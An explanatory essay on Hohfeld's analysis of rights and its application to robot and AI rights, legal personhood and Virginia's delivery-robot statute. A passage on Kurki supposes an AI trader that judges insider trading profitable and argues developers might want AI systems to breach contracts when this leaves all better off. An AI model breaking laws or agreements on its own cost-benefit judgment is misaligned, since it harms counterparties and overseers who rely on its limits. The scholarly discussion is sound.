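# Hohfeld's analysis of rights and its application to AI

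## Hohfeld's scheme and the difference between a claim and a privilege

In 1913, the American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) published a scheme for describing the legal relations that lawyers and others call "rights". He argued that the word covers four different relations: a claim that someone else act or refrain from acting, a privilege of acting oneself, a power to change legal relations, and an immunity from having others change them. Legal philosophers still use the scheme, often in amended form. It can also be used to ask what a proposed right for an AI system would consist of, which is a separate question from whether an AI system can hold one.

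Hohfeld studied at Berkeley and Harvard, taught at Stanford, and moved to Yale in 1914. He published only a handful of articles before he died at thirty-nine, during the influenza pandemic of 1918. He set out his scheme in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), which he wrote mainly for law students. In his annotated edition of the article, Sichelman (2021) counts it among the most-cited law articles of all time and adds that both students and professors have found it hard to parse.

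Hohfeld rejected the assumption that every legal relation comes down to rights and duties. Lawyers tried to analyse trusts, options and corporate interests with those two terms, which he thought were far too few. Part of the trouble was that lawyers often said "right" when they meant a power, a prerogative or a privilege, as a New York judge had remarked in 1852. But Hohfeld believed that the loose words went with confused ideas, so that a judge could start an argument with one kind of right and finish it with another.

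Hohfeld thought formal definitions of such basic relations were unsatisfactory, if not useless, so he set out the terms in pairs of correlatives and opposites. The correlative of a position is what the other party must hold in the same relation. Its opposite is what the same person cannot hold at the same time, towards the same party, about the same matter. There are four pairs of each kind, and the table below lists each pair twice, once from each side.

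| Term | Meaning | Correlative | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (a "right" in the strict sense) | Another party owes one a duty to act or refrain | Duty | No-right |
| Duty | What one party must do, or not do, for another who has a claim to it | Claim | Privilege |
| Privilege | The absence of a duty to refrain | No-right | Duty |
| No-right | The position of someone who has no claim that another refrain | Privilege | Claim |
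| Power | The legal ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | Being open to such a change through another's power | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | Protection from such a change, because the other party lacks the power | Disability | Liability |
| Disability | The lack of a power | Immunity | Power |

Claims, duties, privileges and no-rights concern what people must or may do. The other four terms concern how those positions change, for instance when someone sells a house or waives a debt.

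### Claims and duties

Hohfeld looked to the word "duty" for a strict sense of "right", because he observed that even people who use "right" very loosely tend to think of it as paired with a duty. If X has a right against Y that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and both statements describe the same relation. He suggested "claim" as the best synonym for a right in this sense.

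The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* says that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The claim and the duty have the same content. In an example from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer's *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), John's claim that Mary pay him £100 entails Mary's duty to John to pay him £100, and the duty entails the claim.

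Each claim holds between two parties. A landowner's "right against the world" that people keep out is really a great many claims, one against each other person, and each of those people has a separate duty to keep out. This matters when the landowner gives one person permission to come in, because that person's duty ends while everyone else's remains.

### Privileges and no-rights

X also has a right to walk on the land, but "right" means something different here. It means that X has no duty to Y to stay off, and it puts no duty on Y. Hohfeld called this a privilege. Many later writers call it a "liberty", which he accepted as the closest synonym, though he thought it too likely to suggest physical freedom. He did not use "privilege" to mean a special favour. The privilege against self-incrimination, for example, is the absence of a witness's usual duty to testify, and anybody in the same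 circumstances has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, the right to pick up a shell on a beach.

The table gives duty as the opposite of privilege, but a privilege is the negation only of a duty with contrary content: A has a privilege towards B to do an act exactly when A owes B no duty not to do it. Since A's duty to B is the same relation as B's claim against A, B then has no claim that A refrain. Suppose that X has contracted with Y to go on X's own land. X now has a duty to enter and still has the privilege of entering. The two are compatible because they have the same content, and the privilege excludes only a duty to stay off.

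In symbols, let D(A, B, p) mean that A owes B a duty to do p. Then:

- B has a claim that A do p if and only if D(A, B, p).
- A has a privilege towards B to do p if and only if it is not the case that D(A, B, not-p).
- Hence A has a privilege towards B to do p if and only if B has no claim that A do not-p.

A privilege to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. The definition negates both the duty and its content. Logicians call terms related in this way duals. "Necessary" and "possible" are another such pair, since something is possible when its negation is not necessary. An ordinary free choice therefore requires two privileges, one to do the act and one not to do it. A person with a duty to do the act has only the privilege of doing it.

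Privileges can also begin and end between two particular people. In Hohfeld's example, if X assaults Y, Y gains the privilege of using enough force to repel the attack, because Y's usual duty not to use force on X has ended. For the moment, X has no claim that Y refrain from using that force. English had no single word for X's position, so Hohfeld coined "no-right".

### The shrimp salad

Hohfeld's main example came from John Chipman Gray, a legal scholar who had written in 1909 as though all legal relations were claims or duties. Gray wrote that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for, even though it always gave him colic. Hohfeld found two sets of relations in this remark. Gray has the privilege of eating the salad, as against A, B, C, D and everyone else, and each of them has a no-right that he not eat it. He also has claims that A, B, C and D not interfere with his eating,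 and each of them has a corresponding duty not to interfere.

Hohfeld changed the facts to separate the two sets. A, B, C and D now own the salad. They tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X violates no claim of theirs if he eats the salad, and A violates no claim of X's by holding the dish so tightly that X cannot get at the food. X therefore has a privilege to eat the salad but no claim to non-interference.

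X still has his ordinary claims, such as the claim that A not hit him, and these rule out some ways of keeping him from the dish. Kramer, following the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, argues that any lasting legal system must include basic claims against violence and the like, and that these give people considerable protection when they exercise their privileges. But the protection comes from the separate claims, so it covers only the interference that those claims forbid.

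In the last version, X owns the salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X loses the privilege of eating it as against Y but keeps that privilege as against A, B, C and D, with whom he has no such contract. Eating the salad would breach a duty to Y but not to the others, so the question whether X may eat it has a different answer for Y than for them. X also keeps his claim that Y not eat the salad, even though he has lost his own privilege of eating it as against Y.

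A person can therefore have a claim without the matching privilege, or a privilege without the matching claim. Kramer describes a sharper case, which many people at first think is impossible. Mary can owe John a duty not to do something and also have a claim that he not prevent her from doing it. If she did it she would wrong him, but he would still wrong her by stopping her. A rule that only courts may enforce such duties would produce this result.

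Hohfeld used the same terms when he negotiated his move to Yale. After a year, he would have the "right" to a permanent post at Yale and the "privilege" of going back to Stanford, and Stanford promised him the "right" to return. He therefore had a privilege against Yale, which had no right to make him stay, and a claim against Stanford, which had a duty to take him back.

### *Quinn v. Leathem* and *Mogul Steamship v. McGregor*

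Hohfeld aimed the distinction at judges, and used Lord Lindley's opinion in *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901), a case about interference with a man's business dealings, as an example. Lord Lindley first said that the plaintiff was at liberty to earn his living in his own way and to deal with anyone willing to deal with him. Here "liberty" can only mean a privilege, meaning that the plaintiff had no duty not to trade. Lord Lindley then called the liberty a right and said that "its correlative is the general duty of every one not to prevent" its free exercise, except so far as their own liberty might justify them in doing so.

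That does not follow. The correlative of the plaintiff's privilege of trading is a no-right in other people, who have no claim that he not trade. Whether they also have a duty not to interfere with him is a separate question, as it was with A and the salad dish. Hohfeld suspected that calling the liberty a "right" had caused the mistake by making a duty seem to come with it. He objected to the reasoning, not the result. There might be good grounds for giving traders a claim against some kinds of interference, but he regarded that as a question of justice and policy, which Lord Lindley had not addressed in drawing his inference. Michael Green (2026), in *Non-Justificatory Theories of Rights*, a review in the online law journal Jotwell, calls the step from a privilege to a claim against interference the "cardinal Hohfeldian sin".

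*Mogul Steamship v. McGregor* (1889) shows a different confusion. Lord Bowen saw an apparent conflict between the plaintiffs' right to protection in the legitimate exercise of their trade and the defendants' right to carry on business as seemed best to them. He acknowledged that it was only apparent, but Hohfeld thought that the shifting senses of "right" hid the reason. The plaintiffs' right, if it amounts to anything against the defendants, is a claim that the defendants not do certain things. The defendants' right is a privilege of doing them. The defendants have that privilege only if they owe the plaintiffs no duty to refrain, and in that case the plaintiffs have no such claim. Exactly one of the two rights therefore exists for any given act, and a court that speaks of balancing them is deciding which acts the plaintiffs' claim covers.

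This holds within a single consistent body of law. Green's earlier Jotwell review, *No-Claims* (2025), imagines that Texas passes a statute making a woman who has an abortion owe compensation to the fetus's estate, while California declines to pass one. If the laws of both states apply to a Texan who has an abortion in California, she seems to have both a duty to pay the estate and a privilege of not paying it. One answer is that she has the duty under Texas law and the privilege under California law, so no single body of law contains both. But Green suggests that the United States may itself be one legal system that contains the conflict. This problem did not arise in *Mogul*, where one court was applying one body of law.

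### Duties owed to nobody in particular

The pairing of claims and duties seems less certain outside contracts and trespass. A factory must keep its emissions under a limit and a company must file its accounts on time, but it is hard to name anyone wronged by a late filing. If nobody has a claim in such cases, some duties have no correlative. These examples raise only the question of whether one position can exist without the other. Frydrych (2022), in *Rights Correlativity*, separates that question from whether a claim is the reason for the duty.

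One reply to a duty that seems to have no matching claim is to look harder for the claim's holder. Perry (2009) argues against the pairing of duties and claims in *Correlativity*, but concedes that most earlier counterexamples failed because they overlooked a party who could hold the right. For many regulatory duties, the obvious candidate is the state. Kramer imagines a country in which adults must report their parents' disloyal remarks to a surveillance agency. The parents surely have no claim that their children inform on them, but the children owe the duty to the system of government, and in particular to the agency. Hohfeld's table does not settle who holds a claim, and the answer is more contentious for minimum-wage laws. Kramer gives the claim to the workers, while theorists who tie claims to control over the duty deny that the workers have one, because they cannot waive the employer's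 duty.

Looking for a holder can also make the pairing less informative about regulation, because if the state can always step in as the claimant, the pairing can never fail. Perry also gives a counterexample that is hard to answer this way. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, allows people to recover for harm from a breach of duty that happened before they became legal persons. If a manufacturer's carelessness injures an unborn child, for example, the child could not hold a claim at the time of the breach but can still sue later. Perry infers that some duties in private law forbid a type of conduct without reference to any specific victim. A breach may then create a new duty to pay compensation, which does have a matching claim.

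The better reply is to state the thesis more narrowly. Jonker (2023) presents it as pairing claims with directed duties, which are duties that one party owes to another. Hohfeld's example fits this version, since Y's duty to stay off X's land is owed to X. A duty owed to nobody is then not a counterexample, because the thesis covers only directed duties. On this reading, Perry's manufacturer had an undirected duty to take care and later a directed duty to compensate the child.

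Hohfeld called his eight conceptions "the lowest common denominators of the law", but if undirected duties exist, the table leaves some of the law out. Green attributes to Kramer a more ambitious axiom, on which every duty has at least one matching claim. If Perry's case is a counterexample to anything, it is a counterexample to that axiom. The narrower thesis, that whoever has a claim has it against someone with a duty, is enough for the analysis of rights. But the fact that a regulation imposes a duty does not establish that a particular person has a claim. To show that, one also needs an argument about whom the duty is owed to.

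### Whether a no-right is a legal position

A smaller dispute concerns the no-right, the oddest of Hohfeld's eight terms. Hohfeld gave a claim and its matching duty the same content, but he matched X's privilege of entering with Y's no-right that X shall *not* enter. Halpin (2022), in *On kno-rights and no-rights*, defends this version, on which a claim and a no-right are contradictories, so Y has one exactly when Y lacks the other. Kramer wants all correlatives to share their content, so that Y's no-right is about X's entering and is a position in its own right, that of being unprotected against it. On either version, Y has no claim that X stay off. McBride (2024), in *Keeping Hohfeld Simple*, sides with Kramer. As Green recounts the argument, McBride finds both versions coherent and comprehensive but prefers Kramer's because it is simpler.

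Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore go further. As Green describes their view, a privilege is only the absence of a duty, and an absence has no correlative. In *Replying to Halpin and Kramer* (2019), Hurd and Moore also defend the shift in content as a good thing. Green responds with the example of a workman in New York who has contracted to do a job on someone's land there. Uzbekistan does not regulate the two parties, so the workman has no duty under Uzbek law to go on the land, but it would be strange to conclude that Uzbek law gives him a privilege of staying away. If Green is right, a legal privilege requires more than the absence of a duty, because the legal system must also apply to the parties and permit the act.

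## Powers, immunities and how everyday rights combine them

The salad and shipping examples concerned what people must or may do at a given moment. But in the last salad example, X had the privilege of eating as against Y, then gave it up by contract. The second half of Hohfeld's table covers the ability to make such changes and the positions of the people they affect.

### Powers and liabilities

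Legal relations sometimes change because of events that nobody controls, as when a landowner dies of old age and an heir takes the land. They also change because of people's choices. In those cases, according to Hohfeld, the person "whose volitional control is paramount" has the legal power to make the change. The word "paramount" matters because several people may contribute when land is sold. A clerk may type the deed and a courier may deliver it, but the law treats the owner's decision as what transfers the land. Hohfeld meant this only as an approximate explanation, and thought a closer analysis might be more metaphysical than useful.

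The correlative of a power is a liability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. The midshipman acquires a duty to scrub and loses the privilege of not scrubbing. His liability existed before the order, because the captain could have given him that duty at any time. A liability can also be welcome, as when an owner abandons property and so gives other people the power to become its owner by taking it.

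Hohfeld's most detailed example is an offer by post. A mails B a letter offering to sell a piece of land, Whiteacre, for $10,000. Once the letter arrives, B can bind both of them to a sale by mailing an acceptance. B therefore has a power and A has a liability, though neither has a duty to go through with the sale yet. Suppose the land is worth $15,000. Hohfeld put the value of this relation to B at about $5,000, the difference between the land's value and its price. An analysis limited to claims and duties would miss this value, because B has no claim to the land until there is a contract.

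Lawyers usually say that an offer "remains open". Hohfeld objected that the offer is an event, which is over once B has received the letter, while B's power to accept lasts for a reasonable time unless A revokes the offer first. This gave him an answer to the contracts scholar Langdell, who had argued that an irrevocable offer was legally impossible because both parties' wills must agree when they make a contract. If A sells B an option on the land for a month, B has a power for that month and A has no power to end it, even if A no longer wants to sell. Hohfeld noted that the courts already reached this result, although they explained it in terms of withdrawing offers.

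In ordinary legal speech, "liability" often means a duty or responsibility for damages. Hohfeld used a Virginia statute to distinguish liability from duty. The statute made free white men aged twenty-one to sixty "liable to serve as jurors". Under the statute alone, a man of thirty had a liability to acquire a duty to serve. The duty itself arose only when the litigants and court officers took the steps needed to call him. A man exempt from jury service had an immunity, because the litigants and officers could not give him that duty.

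Hohfeld treated innkeepers in the same way. A treatise on public service companies had said that an innkeeper has a duty to serve every member of the public, but its author found this duty hard to place in the legal system. On Hohfeld's view, the innkeeper has only a liability until a traveller applies properly and offers enough money. By doing so, the traveller exercises a power that creates the innkeeper's duty to take the traveller in.

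*Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have a right to know the asset declarations of both members of parliament and local representatives. Members of parliament must make their declarations public whether or not anyone asks, so citizens have a claim to see them. A local representative has to do so only if a citizen asks, so the citizen has a power to create the duty but no claim until they ask.

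Some powers create further powers. When a principal appoints an agent, the agent may gain the power to sell the principal's property, to bind the principal to contracts or to discharge a debt owed to the principal. The principal takes on the matching liabilities. Lawyers often explained agency with a Latin maxim meaning that whoever acts through another acts himself. Hohfeld thought such metaphors obscured the grant of powers. He also found the word "authority" slippery, because lawyers used it both for the dealings between principal and agent and for the powers and privileges those dealings create.

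### Powers without the privilege of using them

A person can have a power without being permitted to use it. Suppose X owns land and contracts with Y not to sell it to Z. X still has the power to sell to Z, but has a duty to Y not to do so. X therefore has no privilege, as against Y, to do what the sale requires. If X sells to Z anyway, Z gets the land, but X has wronged Y.

Hohfeld distinguished a legal power from the privilege of using it and from the physical ability to do the necessary acts. A forger may be physically able to sign an owner's name on a deed but has no power to sell the land. The difference between power and privilege matters when a legislature wants to stop a kind of transaction. It can forbid the transaction, which takes away the privilege, or make it void, which takes away the power. If it only forbids the transaction, people who go ahead breach a duty, but their transaction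 may still be valid.

### Immunities and disabilities

An immunity is freedom from someone else's power, much as a privilege is freedom from someone else's claim. Ordinary strangers cannot sell or give away a landowner's land, so the landowner has an immunity against each of them, and each has a matching disability. If a writ empowers a sheriff to sell the owner's property, the owner has a liability towards the sheriff instead, though some parcels may still be exempt.

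Tax exemptions show how an immunity differs from a privilege. If the state has not yet taxed a company, the company has no duty to pay, but the state can impose one tomorrow. An exempt company has more protection, because the state lacks the power to impose the tax on it. Hohfeld cited *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee*, a case about company charters. One charter gave a company "all the rights, privileges, and immunities" of an older company that had a tax exemption, but the next charter left out the word "immunity". Justice Peckham thought the omission meant something, because "immunity" describes a tax exemption more accurately than "privilege" does. In *Morgan v. Louisiana*, the court held that the buyer of a railroad company's property and franchise at a foreclosure sale did not acquire the company's exemption.

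An immunity also holds only against particular parties. If a legislature can repeal a company's tax exemption, the company is immune from the tax collector but not from the legislature. Hohfeld noted that litigants had often relied on the constitutional clauses protecting contracts and property to challenge statutes that impaired such exemptions.

The second half of the table is logically simpler than the first. Let Pow(A, B, r) mean that A can change B's legal relation r by a voluntary act. Then:

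- B has a liability towards A about r if and only if Pow(A, B, r).
- B has an immunity against A about r if and only if it is not the case that Pow(A, B, r).

The content r is the same in both lines, so there is no second negation like the one in the definition of a privilege.

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) points out that standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, cannot represent powers, so any change in the rules has to come from outside the system. Markovich and colleagues add operators for action and possibility, and express a power as the possibility that one agent brings about another's duty. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language for writing norms as computer code. eFLINT also separates power from permission, so it can represent a sale that is forbidden but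 still takes effect.

### Ownership as a compound right

Most everyday rights combine several of Hohfeld's positions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, Leif Wenar gives the example of owning a computer and arranges the main parts of that right on two levels.

| Level | Position | What the owner has | What other people have |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Privilege | No duty to refrain from using the computer | A no-right that the owner refrain |
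| First | Claim | A claim that others not use it | A duty not to use it |
| Second | Powers | The ability to waive, annul or transfer the claim | A liability to have their own positions changed |
| Second | Immunity | Protection against others waiving, annulling or transferring the claim | A disability |

The first level concerns use of the computer, and the second concerns changes to the owner's claim. An owner who lends the computer to a friend uses the power to waive the claim. Without the immunity, the claim would give the owner little protection, because a stranger could cancel it by announcing that anyone may use the computer.

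Each part has limits. The owner has no privilege to use the computer to break into someone else's machine, and the state may be able to take the computer as evidence in a criminal case. There can also be a third level, where an immunity protects a power. Under the US Constitution's Takings Clause, for instance, the government cannot simply annul a landowner's power to sell their land.

Hohfeld also compared property interests as collections of legal relations. Someone who owns land outright holds a much larger collection than someone who has only a right of way across it. He rejected the traditional division of property into corporeal and incorporeal kinds, because a legal interest in land is never physical, even though the land is. A single legal phrase can cover two positions. A person who grants land on a condition may later have a "right of entry", which Hohfeld divided into the privilege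 of entering and the power to end the other party's ownership by entering.

Privacy can also be a compound right. Markovich and colleagues say it includes the privilege of not telling others a piece of information, but they regard that privilege as too weak alone. They therefore add an immunity, so that others cannot create a duty to disclose.

### Rights against everyone

The computer owner's claim against everyone is many separate claims, like the landowner's "right against the world". Hohfeld defended this analysis in a second article in 1917. Lawyers classify rights such as ownership as *in rem* and rights such as a creditor's as *in personam*. Hohfeld renamed them "multital" and "paucital" rights. A multital right is one of many "fundamentally similar yet separate rights" that a person has against a large and indefinite class of people.

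In *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, Sreenivasan (2024) describes the choice Hohfeld faced about how to count an owner's claims. If A owns a piece of land and B, C and D are the only other people in the world, A could have either one claim that matches three duties or three claims that each match one duty. Hohfeld chose three claims. He also denied that B, C and D could share a single duty. A shared duty would require C and D, as well as B, to ensure that B stayed out, but B can trespass without C or D breaching any duty. A's privileges, powers and immunities multiply in the same way, so A has a separate immunity against each of the others selling the land.

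If A sells Blackacre to Z, A's claim against B cannot pass to Z, because Z's claim against B is a relation between a different pair of people. Hohfeld therefore described a sale as ending A's relations and creating a similar set for Z. One difference is that A's claim that Z keep out is replaced by Z's claim that A keep out.

James Penner, a property theorist, objects that people would need to know who owns each thing before they could know their duties. That would be too much to ask, but Sreenivasan doubts that they would need to know this. He imagines a hiker who hears on the radio that Blackacre's owner is dying and knows that the owner's daughter will inherit. By evening, the hiker cannot tell which of them owns the land, but he still knows that he has a duty to one of them to keep out.

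Sreenivasan nevertheless grants Penner's premise for the sake of argument and adds a rule to Hohfeld's account: anyone who has a claim against one person as a property right has the same kind of claim against every other person. Someone who knows this rule and knows that the land belongs to somebody else can work out their own duty without knowing the owner's name.

Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, makes a different criticism, that Hohfeld failed to account for how useful the distinction between rights *in rem* and *in personam* is, both for thinking and for setting norms. This criticism has some merit, because a list of separate claims leaves out why they belong together. Suppose everyone in the world separately promises X to do something. X then has a claim against everyone, but those promises will not bind a child born tomorrow. If X owns land, however, the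 child will have a duty to keep off it, at least once old enough to have duties. Sreenivasan uses this automatic extension to newcomers to define rights *in rem*. Hohfeld's separate claims correctly describe who owes what to whom, but one also needs the rule that generates them.

### What makes a position a right

Hohfeld reserved the strict sense of "right" for claims, but many philosophers also count some privileges, powers and immunities as rights. Hart showed that not all of these can be rights. If a city council has no power to award you a pension, you have an immunity against its doing so. Yet it would be odd to call this immunity a right, so a right must require something more.

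There are two main theories of what makes a position a right. Hart defended the will theory, on which a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. In Hohfeld's terms, every right then includes a power over a claim, such as the power to waive it. On the interest theory, a position is a right if it serves its holder's interests. For a claim, this means that the other party's duty serves those interests. Both theories can explain why the immunity in the pension example is not a right, because it gives you no control over anyone's duty and doesn't benefit you.

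Interest theory and will theory give different results for other immunities. The US Congress has no power to require citizens to kneel every day before a cross, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this immunity as a core part of their right to religious freedom. Interest theorists can easily call it a right. But an immunity does not include a power over a claim, so on a strict will theory it is not a right by itself.

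A debt is an easier case. If Mary owes John £100, John can insist on payment or release her, which gives him the control that will theorists require. He also benefits from the payment, but his wife may benefit just as much, so interest theorists need to explain why only he has the claim. Joseph Raz's version of the interest theory requires the holder's interest to be a sufficient reason for putting someone else under a duty. The will theory gives a simpler answer here, because only John can release Mary.

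An infant is a much harder case for the will theory. Infants cannot waive or enforce anyone's duties, so on this theory they have no rights, not even a right against torture. Will theorists can still say that everyone has a duty not to torture infants, but not that infants have a matching right. Giving a guardian control over the duty would not help, because no guardian may waive it. On the interest theory, the infant has the right because the duty protects it from serious harm. The same disagreement arises over comatose adults and animals, and it bears on whether an AI system could hold rights. Will theorists also cannot recognise rights that ordinary adults are unable to waive, such as the right not to be enslaved.

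The interest theory has difficulty explaining rights that mainly serve someone other than their holder. Parents may have a right to child benefit payments, for example, but the children's interests justify the payments. Raz accepts that a journalist's right to protect sources rests on the public's interest in an independent press. The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that the journalist's own interest is then not a sufficient reason for the duty, although Raz's definition requires it to be.

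Sreenivasan proposes combining the two theories, so that a claim gives its holder as much control over the duty as serves the holder's interests. A creditor could then have full control over a debt, and an infant could have no control over the duty not to torture it, yet both would have claims. But this proposal still depends on the holder's own interests, so it does not obviously help with the journalist's case. Wenar argues that rights have six functions rather than one. Other philosophers suspect that the two main theories are deadlocked because there is no single concept of a right for them to explain.

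## Who can hold a right: legal personhood, robots and AI systems

Hohfeld's table lists the positions that parties can hold towards each other, but it does not specify who or what can be a party, and its definitions do not rule out robots.

Hohfeld thought that the parties to a legal relation had to be human. In his 1917 article, he argued against treating a right *in rem* as a right against a thing. The purpose of law, he wrote, is to regulate the conduct of human beings, so legal relations must "be predicated of such human beings" if their meaning is to be clear and direct. In a 1909 article on the debts of corporations, he had treated even a corporation as a group of individuals doing business in a particular legal form.

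His reason supports limiting who can have duties better than it supports limiting who can hold claims. A rule can regulate the conduct only of something that can follow it, and a power is useless to something that cannot choose to exercise it. But a claim-holder need not do anything. When the law forbids adults to hurt an infant, it regulates the adults' conduct, and they can owe that duty to the infant.

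David Gunkel, a professor of communication technology, uses Hohfeld's analysis to argue that robot rights need not be human rights. Gunkel (2020) points out in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* that Hohfeld divided rights into parts without explaining who has them or why. If the parts are separate, a legislature can give a robot one of them and withhold the rest. For example, two French lawyers have proposed a right to privacy for home devices such as Alexa, to protect the family's data, and a legislature could grant this without also giving the devices a right to vote.

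This is a reply to people who reject robot rights because they imagine robots voting. It does not show that a robot can hold any right, and Gunkel says he cannot answer whether one can.

### Why holding a right may not make something a legal person

Whether an AI system could hold a right is a separate question from whether it would then be a legal person, but what the legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls the Orthodox View ties the two closely together. Kurki (2023) lists several versions of this view in *Legal Personhood*. On one, a legal person is anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty. Another requires both. A New York court took this second position in 2014 when it refused rights to a chimpanzee, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. But infants cannot bear them either, and they are legal persons. A third version, common in civil-law countries, treats personhood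 as a capacity to hold rights, which the legal system must grant before an entity can hold any.

Kurki (2019) thinks that the first version counts too many things as persons. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* imagines a society where people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act banning certain acts of gratuitous cruelty to them. On the interest theory, the ban gives the robots rights if they have "ultimate value", which roughly means that they matter for their own sake. If any right were enough for personhood, the robots would now be legal persons. Yet animals hold similar rights, as enslaved people once did, and lawyers classify both as non-persons. Kurki thinks the robots would probably become persons if they could no longer be owned and had wide-ranging protections, so that trying to shut one down counted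 as attempted homicide.

Going through the Act relation by relation, which Kurki does not do, shows how little it would change. Everyone would have a duty not to commit the banned acts, and each robot would have the matching claims. The owner would keep the privilege of using the robot and the power to sell it. The robot would gain no powers, and no immunity against being sold or against repeal of the Act. Ending ownership would change much more, because it would remove the owner's powers.

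On the will theory, the robots would be in the same position as infants. The Act would protect them without giving them any rights, unless they could control other people's duties.

Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of many legal positions. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, call this a "cluster" view, and call the view that a single right or duty is enough for personhood "singularist". A singularist asks whether an AI has the feature that justifies some particular right, such as sentience for protection against cruelty. Someone who holds a cluster view asks how many of an ordinary adult's legal positions an AI should have. AI systems treated like children would be protected from harm but could not make contracts on their own, while those treated like companies could make contracts and sue but would have few protections.

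### What claims, duties and powers would demand of an AI

Kurki separates passive personhood, which consists of claims, from onerous personhood, which consists of duties. A third part, which he discusses under the heading of commerce, consists mainly of owning things and having the powers to buy, sell and make contracts. An AI could qualify for one part and not another.

To hold claims, an AI would normally need ultimate value. It could then be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or someone in a coma. Kurki argues that rivers and religious idols lack such value and so cannot hold claims, even where legislatures and courts have declared that they can. He makes an exception for an AI that administers a project set up by humans. Companies can hold claims for a similar reason, since they are shared human projects.

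Many writers on legal personhood disagree with this restriction. They think the law can make virtually anything a legal person, which Kurki calls the "Anything-Goes View". Kurki's position rests on a moral premise, so people who disagree about whether an AI matters for its own sake will also disagree about whether it can hold claims.

To bear duties, by contrast, an AI must be able to take the law into account, but it need not be conscious or deserve blame. Kurki imagines an AI that trades shares and calculates that insider trading will be profitable, even after allowing for the risk of getting caught. Heavier fines would change that calculation, so punishment could deter it. The AI must own property to pay a fine. If it owns nothing, a court could threaten to disable it. The threat would work even if the AI had no instinct for self-preservation, because a disabled AI cannot pursue its goals.

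Kurki objects to simply making developers build AI systems that never break the law. He thinks that some programmers would refuse, that an AI might misunderstand the law, and that a breach can leave everyone better off. Suppose a hotel moves a family of four to a place across the road, at a 30 per cent discount, so that a party of twelve can take the whole building. The hotel has broken its contract, but all the guests are happy, and a developer might want an AI to do the same.

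Kurki's case for punishing AI systems contains some tension. He says that programmers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do, which is one reason not to put all the responsibility on them. But deterrence works only if the system responds to sanctions fairly predictably. His historical parallel is also uncomfortable. The slave states of the American South held enslaved people criminally responsible while denying them most rights, and this protected slave owners as well as third parties.

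In Kurki's view, an AI's ability to hold commercial powers depends on whether other people can rely on it. The AI needs no inner experience of what a contract is, as long as a business partner can count on it to adjust its behaviour after signing one. The partner can treat it as though it had beliefs and intentions.

Gunkel says the will theory sets a higher bar than the interest theory. That is true for infants and elephants, but an AI system could satisfy the will theory without satisfying the interest theory. If the law gave it the power, an AI that manages its own contracts could decide whether to collect or waive a debt, even if it had no interests for the debtor's duty to serve. A robot that felt pain but could not manage its affairs would satisfy only the interest theory. Will theorists could exclude the AI that manages contracts by requiring a conscious will, but they would then need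 to explain why control over a duty is not enough.

### Virginia's delivery robots

Virginia passed a law on delivery robots in 2017. It covers powered devices of up to 500 pounds, not counting cargo, that carry goods mainly along sidewalks and can navigate with or without a person controlling them. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* section gives a device on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance", subject to the section's other requirements.

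Here "rights" covers at least a privilege and a claim. The table breaks the phrase into its parts and adds related rules from the same section and from the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*. It does not yet specify whether the robot or its operator holds these positions.

| Position | What it covers | Position of others |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Travelling along sidewalks and over crosswalks | Others have a no-right that the device stay off |
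| Claim | Drivers giving way where they would have to do so for a pedestrian | Drivers have a duty to give way |
| Duty | Obeying signals, staying at or below 10 miles per hour, not blocking the way, yielding to pedestrians | Pedestrians, other road users or the state have a claim |
| Immunity | Protection from a local ban on the slower roads that state law opens to devices | Local governments have a disability |
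| Liability | Being open to a local ban on designated sidewalks and crosswalks | Local governments have a power |

The device's position in relation to drivers is much like a pedestrian's, but it has to yield to pedestrians, who have no such general duty to one another. A pedestrian hit by a car also has the power to sue the driver, and the phrase was probably not meant to give a robot that power.

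Gunkel cited the law as an example of rights that are not human rights, though he accepted that the legislature was not trying to settle whether robots are persons. In an August 2022 blog post, *The Virginia Incident*, Thomas Basbøll argued that the robots have no rights at all. He and Gunkel eventually agreed on how to state their disagreement. Gunkel holds that the device itself has the rights and responsibilities, so drivers have legal relations with the robots, while Basbøll holds that drivers have those relations with the people or companies that operate the robots.

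Basbøll compares a robot to a plank that someone carries down the street. If the plank hits a passer-by, the person carrying it, not the plank, has breached a duty. Similarly, he argues that a driver who runs over a delivery robot violates the operator's right.

The clauses about operators mostly support Basbøll's view. Each device must display a way to identify its operator, which the Code defines as the entity, or its agent, that directly controls or monitors the device. Basbøll infers that a device has no rights apart from its operator, but that does not quite follow, because a child may have a guardian and still hold claims of its own. The insurance clause is better evidence, at least about responsibilities, because it requires the operator to carry at least $100,000 of cover for damage caused by its devices.

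Another clause makes anyone who uses a device to commit a crime criminally responsible. This treats the robot as a tool, but the clause doesn't settle the dispute on its own, because an adult who uses a child to steal is also guilty, even though the child is a person.

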